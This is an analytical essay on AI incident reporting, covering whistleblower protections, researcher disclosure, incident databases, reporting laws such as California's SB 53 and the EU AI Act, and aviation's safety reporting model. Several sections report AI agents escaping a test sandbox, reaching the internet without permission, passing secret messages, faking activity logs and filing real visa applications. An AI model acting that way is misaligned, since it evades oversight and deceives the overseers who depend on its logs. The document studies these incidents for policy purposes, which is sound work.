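California's rule is narrow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does damage worth over $1 billion. The rule would not protect an engineer at the lender whose model wrongly refused loans, because the lender isn't a frontier developer (a company that trains the very largest models). An older state law might protect her if the refusals were illegal.

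*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" seems too strong, because the law also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An employee can report a violation of those frameworks without showing that a catastrophe is likely.

SB 53's burden of proof also helps employees who report harms. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Under FindLaw's text of SB 53, a covered employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

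SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports, but the ban doesn't apply to conversations with journalists. So the OpenAI employees who talked to Reuters about the wiki couldn't have relied on the ban.

Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to EU rules that a whistleblower is protected if she goes public after the authorities fail to act within three months, or immediately if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. She may reveal trade secrets only if that is necessary to expose the violation and serves the public interest. If she suffers retaliation, her employer must prove that its actions had nothing to do with her report.

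She can also write anonymously to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and answer its questions through a secure inbox (European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The office opened this channel before the legal protection began, so users at first had to rely mainly on confidentiality, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

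Koivula and Koch warn that it is unclear whether the EU rules cover risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This gap is serious because almost all the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 began in tests or internal research. The rules also require a working relationship governed by EU law, which probably excludes most employees of American developers.

Six senators from both parties introduced the federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month two of its sponsors offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

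The bill would protect people who warn about dangers that are neither illegal nor catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues favor it, and Koch runs an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, so they are advocates. But they are right that the standard isn't radical, since federal law has for decades protected government employees who report such dangers. The bill would also stop companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to private arbitration, which keeps disputes and the evidence in them out of public view.

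### Users and victims

Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, may come to light only if those people report them. A victim should keep a copy of what the system told her, since the company may not keep one.

An outsider who finds a harm also needs somewhere to send the evidence. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office must review only developers' reports and may ignore the public's. The EU is more open to outside complaints. Since August 2026, any person or organization has been able to complain to the AI Office about the providers it supervises (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

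Complaints are a poor way to find harms that are visible only across many cases. A loan applicant cannot tell a wrongful refusal from a justified one. A consumer group that collected several hundred applications might see the difference, but it would first need a reason to suspect the model.

### Researchers

Researchers can test a system themselves, so they can find a fault before anyone complains. But they usually can't show how many people the fault has hurt.

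In coordinated flaw disclosure, a practice used in software security for decades, a researcher privately tells the developer about a fault and how to reproduce it. The developer gets time to confirm and fix the fault before the researcher publishes. If other companies' systems may have the same fault, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can warn those companies.

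AI has no settled process for outsiders to report flaws or incidents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organizations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the same attack might work on several companies' models.

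The group designed FLARE-AI to fix this. A researcher fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and chooses which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. The system doesn't store the report. It handles reports involving child sexual abuse material separately, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. The group consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but hasn't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

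A better reporting form doesn't help if the developer's terms of service forbid the test. To find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a researcher may have to ask for it hundreds of times, which looks like misuse. The company can suspend her account, which prevents her from repeating the test or checking whether the company has fixed the fault. Publishing her results also proves that she broke the terms, so she may fear a lawsuit.

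In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They also asked developers to promise not to suspend these testers' accounts, with either independent review of who qualifies or a fair way to appeal. A promise not to sue gives testers little protection by itself, because a company can still stop their research by suspending their accounts.

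Companies can reasonably object that criminals would also call themselves researchers. Conditions on conduct, such as reporting promptly and not harming real people or opening their data, would deal with much of this problem. The promises would also be voluntary, so a company that expected bad findings could decline to make them.

### Journalists and lawsuits

Journalists can combine evidence that no single source holds, such as an employee's account, a victim's messages and a researcher's data. Reuters did this with the German wiki, and Airwars does similar work on airstrikes. But reporters have limited time and understandably prefer to cover deaths, famous companies and new kinds of failure. They are unlikely to report that a chatbot gave someone bad medical advice if it has already happened to thousands of others.

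A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not give a reporter. This happens in discovery, when each side must produce relevant documents. Courts generally require a plausible claim before they allow discovery, so lawsuits are better for showing what a company knew about a suspected harm than for finding a harm nobody suspects. Settlements and confidentiality orders can also keep the documents from the public.

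Fear of discovery also discourages companies from recording harms. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, blames this fear for much of the industry's failure to share incidents (McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. That verdict would give a company lawyer good reason to discourage detailed accounts of harm.

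McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a way that doesn't increase liability. This would probably make products safer, but it could also leave less evidence for a court to find. A House Democrat has drafted legislation to make lawsuits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would let more victims get company documents, but companies might create fewer of them.

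### What the public databases count

Three public databases collect incidents found through these channels. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. By October 2025, it held 1,200 incidents, supported by 5,300 reports. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news sources. AIAAIC also takes public submissions, but its definition of an incident requires that the event "becomes public". All three therefore miss most harms that nobody has written about.

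In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared California's records of self-driving car collisions with those in the AI Incident Database. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state recorded at least one collision every month and as many as 22. The AI Incident Database never had more than four a month, and had none in over half of the months.

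The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199. Part of the mismatch arises because the state counts minor bumps, while the database includes crashes outside California and cars with human drivers. Even so, someone who followed only the database could hardly have told when collisions in California were rising or falling.

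News coverage and databases can also amplify each other. In 2026, a blog post on the AI Incident Database's website described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, cite this as a reason to take more care with such statements. Coverage like the *Guardian*'s can prompt more articles about deepfakes, which the database then collects.

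A rising count is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on how often using the system causes harm, how much people use it, and what share of the harms somebody records. In this invented example, the count doubles for four different reasons.

| | Harms per million uses | Uses (millions) | Share recorded | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 500 | 10% | 100 |
| AI becomes more dangerous | 4 | 500 | 10% | 200 |
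| People use it more | 2 | 1,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Press coverage or reporting improves | 2 | 500 | 20% | 200 |
| AI becomes safer, but use and recording both double | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

In the last case each use is half as dangerous as before, yet a newspaper could accurately report that AI incidents had doubled.

### Why honest companies look worse

The share of harms recorded also differs between companies. Suppose two companies each handle 100 million chatbot conversations a month and cause 200 serious harms. The open company has a prominent complaint button, reads its logs and publishes the 120 harms it finds. The closed company does little of this and publishes 20. Customers would conclude that the open company is six times as dangerous. If the open company halved its harms to 100 and still found 60 percent of them, it would publish 60 and look three times as dangerous as the closed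 company, which still caused 200.

An exposure-adjusted rate divides harms by use, such as crashes per million miles, and can suggest a different trend from the raw count. For self-driving cars in California, Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents was flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

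They could calculate that rate only because California makes companies report their mileage. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use crudely, from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A regulator could cheaply improve such estimates by requiring AI companies to publish how much people use their products.

The open company still looks six times as dangerous after adjusting for exposure. Both companies have the same number of conversations, so their published rates are 1.2 and 0.2 per million.

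To correct for openness, someone has to estimate how many reports are missing. An auditor could read a random sample of conversations, but at a rate of two harms per million conversations, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. Finding about ten would take five million conversations. AI models can read that many, but they can miss cases, as they did in Anthropic's first search of its own records. The auditor would also have to protect users' privacy.

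A cheaper method is to collect harms from other sources and check what share of them each company had already published. Suppose an auditor uses hospital records, lawsuits and complaints to consumer groups to identify 50 harms from each company's chatbot. The open company had published 30 of its 50, or 60 percent, and the closed company only 5, or 10 percent. The auditor divides each company's total published count by its share, which gives 120 / 0.6 = 200 for the open company and 20 / 0.1 = 200 for the closed one, and correctly concludes that the two companies caused equal harm.

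Epidemiologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease their records have missed. It assumes that the harms the auditor finds are no more likely than others to be in the company's own reports. That is doubtful if a company mostly publishes harms that outsiders are about to discover. If 15 of the closed company's 20 published harms were on the auditor's list, the estimate would fall to 20 / 0.3, or about 67, which is about a third of the true number.

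The auditor can reduce this problem by using sources the company can't see, or by sending test complaints and checking whether staff record them. Publishing the share of known harms that each company had reported would also give customers a reason to prefer the more open company, which reported 60 percent, to its competitor, which reported 10 percent.

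## Laws that require incident reports

A company with a bad record has little reason to publish it, so several governments now require incident reports. A reporting law has to specify who must report, which events count, when the reporting period starts, who receives the report, how much becomes public, and what the penalties are for failing to report or reporting falsely. A weakness in one of these rules can make the others ineffective. For example, a 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to an event that falls outside the law's definition of an incident.

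Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no US federal law that broadly requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Developers are instead subject to state laws, the EU's AI Act, and older rules on car safety and disclosure to investors.

| Rule | In force | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
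|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident, which in most cases means death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Beginning of 2027 | Large AI developers | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours |
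| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Depends on the rules for high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases |
| Federal crash-reporting order | June 2021, amended June 2025 | Companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Certain crashes with the software on in the previous 30 seconds | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some others |
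| Securities rule on cyber incidents | December 2023 | Publicly listed companies | Cyber incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it matters |

New York's law changed after the governor first signed it in December 2025. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so earlier descriptions can be out of date. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Fischer and Presta say no agent breakout so far has clearly met the three states' shared definition.

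Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has little effect until the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Most of them were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Who must report, and which events count

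The state laws leave out most organizations that use AI. California's SB 53 requires reports only from companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A pharmacy with a bad chatbot or a lender with a faulty model therefore does not have to report harm under this law.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents, could apply to a lender's credit-scoring model. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, and its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The model's provider would probably have to report it for refusing people because of their ethnicity, but probably not for refusing them because of a software error that affected everyone equally.

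The federal crash-reporting order has the most practical trigger of the seven rules. A company must report a qualifying crash if the driving software was on within the previous 30 seconds, whether or not the software caused it. This removes a lawyer's best reason to delay, that the cause is still unclear. No crash would alert a chatbot's developer to harm, but a similar rule could require a report when a family, a doctor or the police contact the developer about a death and the person's conversations with the chatbot.

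### When the clock starts

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a 15-day rule that covered the breach would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. A 72-hour rule would have required one by 15 August. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days that OpenAI took to notice the breach.

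Accounts from December 2025 differ on what starts New York's reporting deadline. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say it runs from the company's determination that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says companies must also report if they reasonably believe one has occurred. The difference matters because a company can delay its determination by keeping a case under investigation for weeks. The deadline in the securities rule also runs from the company's own decision, but the rule requires the company to decide without unreasonable delay.

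A law also has to specify whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting period. The OpenAI leaders who handled the Hugging Face attack in July didn't know about the warning signs that another team had seen in late May. SB 53 doesn't specify which employee has to discover an incident for the 15 days to begin. If the period began when anyone responsible for safety or security learned the basic facts, companies would have a reason to pass warnings to their leaders quickly.

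Short deadlines work only if the first report can be incomplete. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report later but doesn't require it to. The official form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could comply with a single paragraph and never explain the cause. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet their duties under Article 55. It is stricter than SB 53 because it calls for updates and a final report.

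### Who reads the report

California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, described on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office can share reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but nobody can obtain them through a public records request. Even legislators' copies may omit whatever the company calls a trade secret, according to CalMatters (2025).

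The public will get an annual summary with anonymized incident totals. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If a summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing happened or nobody reported anything. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences a report will have.

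Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's reporting articles require a developer to tell the victim. All 50 US states have laws that require this for data breaches, as Merken and Scarcella point out, but only when certain kinds of personal information are exposed. OpenAI's agent apparently reached no patient records. Even under a much broader version of SB 53, OpenAI could have reported the breach to California on time without telling Australia about it.

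### What silence costs

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under the law for failing to do so. Late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis. New York's law allowed penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when the governor first signed it, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Victims can't sue under New York's law, according to IRMI.

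These penalties are too small to change many decisions. A developer like the lender in the earlier example, with $10 million at stake and a one in five chance of exposure, would save money by reporting only if the penalty exceeded $40 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation raises the average cost of silence from $2 million to $2.2 million.

The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million. If the company expected the full fine, it would report even with a 2 percent chance of exposure, because the fine alone would make silence cost an average of 0.02 × $600 million = $12 million. Regulators seldom impose the maximum on a first offender, so the deterrent is weaker in practice, but still far stronger than California's.

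Reporting laws need a separate penalty for false reports, because a company can report on time and still leave out important facts. Cruise filed its federal crash report the day after the accident but omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and it later admitted to a federal crime. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

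### Two cases under each rule

The table below applies the rules to the Medicare breach and to a death like that of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. He died before most of these rules took effect, so the table shows what would apply if all of them had been in force. The last row covers the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026.

| Rule | Medicare portal breach | Chatbot death |
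|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Out: no death, injury or catastrophe | Probably out: the developer hadn't lost control of the model |
| Article 55 | Doubtful: none of the listed harms, and the agent was doing internal research | In, if it happened in the EU and the model contributed |
| Article 73 | Out: not a high-risk system | Out for a general-purpose chatbot |
| Crash-reporting order | Out | Out |
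| Securities rule | Out, unless the breach endangered a listed company's own systems or data and mattered to investors | Out: not a cyber incident |
| Federal guidance | Probably in, but voluntary | Probably out |

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident could leave out a death. The law covers a single death if it results from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from "loss of control" of a model. Otherwise, the harm must come from a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. The law doesn't define loss of control, so a family's lawyer could argue that a chatbot that ignores its safeguards is out of control, but the company would reply that the chatbot was answering questions as designed.

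The EU's definition fits this case much better because it includes any incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death. A company can still dispute the cause, as OpenAI does in the Raine case. The code of practice gives a developer ten days to report after it learns that its model was involved, so a developer that doesn't accept the connection may never treat the deadline as having started.

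Another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Those totals will be useful, but they won't show how many of those users came to harm.

### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face attack

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A spokesperson for the office added that the law wasn't meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

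KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this overstates the exclusion. It applies to only one category, models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, the agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception the test was not designed to elicit.

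The deception would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI could argue that it didn't. Snow was clearly right about the categories that require harm, but the deception category is less clear. Under SB 53, the developer makes that judgment first, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it doesn't have to report.

Some of these gaps were deliberate. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", partly to address opponents' concerns. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

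OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may be sincere, but it would also suit OpenAI, whose worst incident is already public, because a broader law would make its competitors disclose theirs.

The state has also pursued OpenAI over the attack without a reporting violation. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have hidden its role. But a developer whose incident no victim has noticed will see that California wouldn't have penalized silence and might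 well sue over the incident itself.

### The dispute in Europe

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. As Fischer and Presta explain, the attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is voluntary and can't expand the Act's definition.

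The Act also exempts research, and both companies' break-ins happened during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This dispute is the more important one because, if every test that goes wrong is exempt, Article 55 will not cover most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026.

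Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) explains that the AI Office only sent the two companies requests for information, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Some reports described this as an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said in October that the EU was investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had opened an investigation.

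On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to the same maximum of 3 percent for ignoring a formal request for information or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that had no duty to report an incident could therefore still face a large fine for misdescribing it when asked.

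### The federal guidance and the White House's demand

In October 2026, the US government began to build a reporting system around a different trigger. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test advanced agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the definitions.

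The administration defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The AI system is the source of the incident, not the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cyber incident. The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides malicious instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

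This definition fits the 2026 cases far better than the state laws do. Anthropic's model filed real visa applications when it should have used a practice form, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. That seems to be a control incident, although nobody hacked anything or was hurt.

The guidance also covers control near misses, which are events that stopped short of an incident but made one imminent or reasonably foreseeable. It gives companies channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. It asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

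The strongest argument for near-miss reporting comes from OpenAI, which saw its agents reach the internet without permission about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Under the October definitions, that was at least a near miss and probably an incident. If a law had required OpenAI to describe it to an outside agency, someone there might have asked whether it was safe to continue the hacking tests. The agency might also have missed its significance, as OpenAI's staff did, but the report would at least have gone to people with no deadline to meet.

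The White House has gone further in its statements. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October that developers must immediately disclose any incident involving their models and act quickly to repair any harm. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. According to Hoefer, the demand came after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, so it is less likely to have prompted that disclosure.

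The demand doesn't seem to rest on any law, so the word "must" is misleading. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal statute that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The administration can put pressure on developers in other ways, including through its own purchases of AI, and six large companies signed a White House accord in September that commits them to controls and audits. But a company can't easily tell how soon "immediately" is, which incidents count, or what will happen if it doesn't report.

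California could give federal guidance some legal force. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and would violate state law if it failed to meet that standard. The October guidance might not qualify, and even if it did, it would bind only developers that chose to follow it.

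Congress was considering several bills as of mid-September. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would require companies to report dangerous behavior by their AI systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. The first bill would do more for incident reporting because companies would have to report dangerous behavior even if it hadn't hurt anyone.

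### Too many reports, or too few

Researchers generally want the laws to require reports of more kinds of events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that governments specify which data developers must keep and make it easier to trace an agent to its owner. Easier tracing would have helped the moderators of the German wiki. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that California needs to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

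Broader triggers could overwhelm the officials who have to read the reports. Services Australia took four days to pass on even a single email about a real break-in. Suppose a developer runs a billion tests a year, and in one of every 10,000 an agent does something minor that it wasn't supposed to do. A duty to report each case would produce 100,000 reports a year. At an hour each, reading them would take about 50 full-time officials for that company alone.

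Companies might also report defensively. A lawyer who fears a penalty for omission can file everything in vague language, which satisfies the law but hides the important cases among trivial ones. This is especially likely with near misses, because what was "reasonably foreseeable" is a matter of opinion. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew and when is very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, so companies also have a reason to write as little as they can. Legal protection for reports might make companies more candid, but it wouldn't reduce the number of reports they file.

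Setting different requirements for serious and minor incidents would reduce the burden of reporting. The US order on reporting crashes that involve automated driving already does this. Companies must report serious crashes promptly but can report lesser ones monthly. An AI law could require a full account whenever an AI agent reaches a computer outside the company without permission, and only a quarterly count of minor lapses inside a test. The boundary should depend on facts that an engineer can check in a log, such as whether the agent reached an outside system, and as little as possible on predictions of catastrophe.

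Tiers don't help if the company never looks for incidents. Every reporting deadline in the state laws runs from when the company discovers or determines something, so a larger penalty for late reports also gives companies more reason to discover less. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. But the law doesn't prescribe a standard, so a developer can avoid fines by promising little. Article 55 is better on paper, since it requires developers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them.

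A more direct rule would require developers to search their test records at fixed intervals and report how many runs they searched, how they searched them, and what they found. Anthropic published roughly this in July, when it reported its first three break-ins. The search had missed some transcripts, but outsiders at least knew that it had happened and how large it was. If every developer reported these figures, a regulator could distinguish companies that searched and found nothing from those that hadn't searched.

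## Legal protection for those who report

When a company searches its records and finds a harm, it also produces evidence that a regulator, prosecutor or victim can use against it. Legislators can offset this risk with a safe harbor, a rule that shields an organization or person from some penalty, claim or use of evidence if stated conditions are met. The term covers five different protections, and people who disagree about safe harbors often have different ones in mind.

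### Five kinds of protection

In the earlier formula, a company reports a harm when its cost of reporting, D, is less than p(L + F), where p is the chance of exposure, L is the liability it would then face, and F is the penalty for concealment. Each legal protection changes this comparison differently.

| Protection | Who gains | Who loses | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waived or reduced penalty | Whoever reports | The public, if the penalty was deterring carelessness | D falls by the fine |
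| Confidentiality (the authority knows who reported but tells nobody) | Whoever reports | Victims and customers who would have learned of the harm | D falls by the lost business and the claims that publicity would bring |
| Removal of identities (even the authority can't tell who reported) | Whoever reports, and anyone the report names | The regulator, which can't check the account, order a repair or compare companies | D falls as with confidentiality, and a leak does less damage |
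| Bar on using the report as evidence | Whoever reports | Victims, who must prove the same facts another way | D falls by whatever the report would have added to damages or fines |
| Immunity from victims' claims | Whoever reports | Victims, who lose their compensation | D falls by all the damages |

Immunity encourages reporting only if a company has to report to get it. If immunity also covers unreported harms, it removes L as well, and a company loses almost nothing by staying silent.

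Confidentiality can greatly reduce the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile. For the lender whose model wrongly refused several thousand people, reporting openly cost $10 million, so it reported only if the penalty for concealment was above $40 million. If the regulator instead keeps the report secret and imposes no fine, the lender spends $0.5 million on staff time and still has a one in five chance of being found out and owing $10 million, so reporting costs an average of $2.5 million. Silence costs an average of $2 million plus a fifth of the penalty, so any penalty above $2.5 million is enough. The lender faces the same expected liability either way, so only the staff time and the penalty affect its choice.

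The refused applicants gain nothing directly from this report and still have a one in five chance of learning what happened. The regulator can make the lender correct the model and warn other lenders, but if it tells the applicants, the lender's costs go back above 10.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In the 1970s, a controller cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. He landed safely and reported the episode to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It was the second such report, so the system's staff alerted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a history of the program's early years, describes the case.

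The FAA regulates US aviation and pays for its safety reporting system, but NASA runs the system. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send NASA a report form with a strip that carries their name. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the accident investigators, with copies to the FAA and the names still attached.

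For all other reports, a NASA analyst may phone the reporter for more detail. NASA then stamps the identification strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then deletes anything in the account that could identify the reporter or anyone else. NASA reports urgent hazards to the FAA without names.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports or to use them in enforcement. If it hears about the violation from someone else, it can still investigate and record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend her license if she can show the receipt and meets four conditions:

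- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The system waives a penalty, removes identities from the report and bars one agency from using it. It gives no immunity from victims' claims, but reported events usually have no victim because the system excludes accidents.

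### What made pilots trust it

The FAA ran a similar program itself in 1975 and offered to waive penalties, but few people reported. Pilots believed the agency had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. After NASA took over in 1976, Eisenbraun writes, the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA had already offered the waiver, so much of the increase probably came from having reports go to NASA instead, and from the support of pilots' organizations, which NASA's involvement helped to win.

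The waiver also matters. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a program that at first gave immunity to people who reported near collisions. When the agency withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the FAA abandoned the program.

In 1979, the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver in NASA's system as well. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond's critics replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed the 45-day deadline then in force for asking NASA about them.

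They compromised by narrowing the waiver. A report had protected everyone involved in an event, but since 1979 it has protected only the person who files it, and only if that person has a clean record. Eisenbraun worried that this would reduce or distort the reports, but they kept coming. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the reporting system's newsletter, NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start and now generally receives more than 10,000. These figures suggest that a reporting system can survive without protecting everyone involved. They don't show that the narrower waiver works better, because air traffic has grown and organizations can now forward copies of reports from their own systems.

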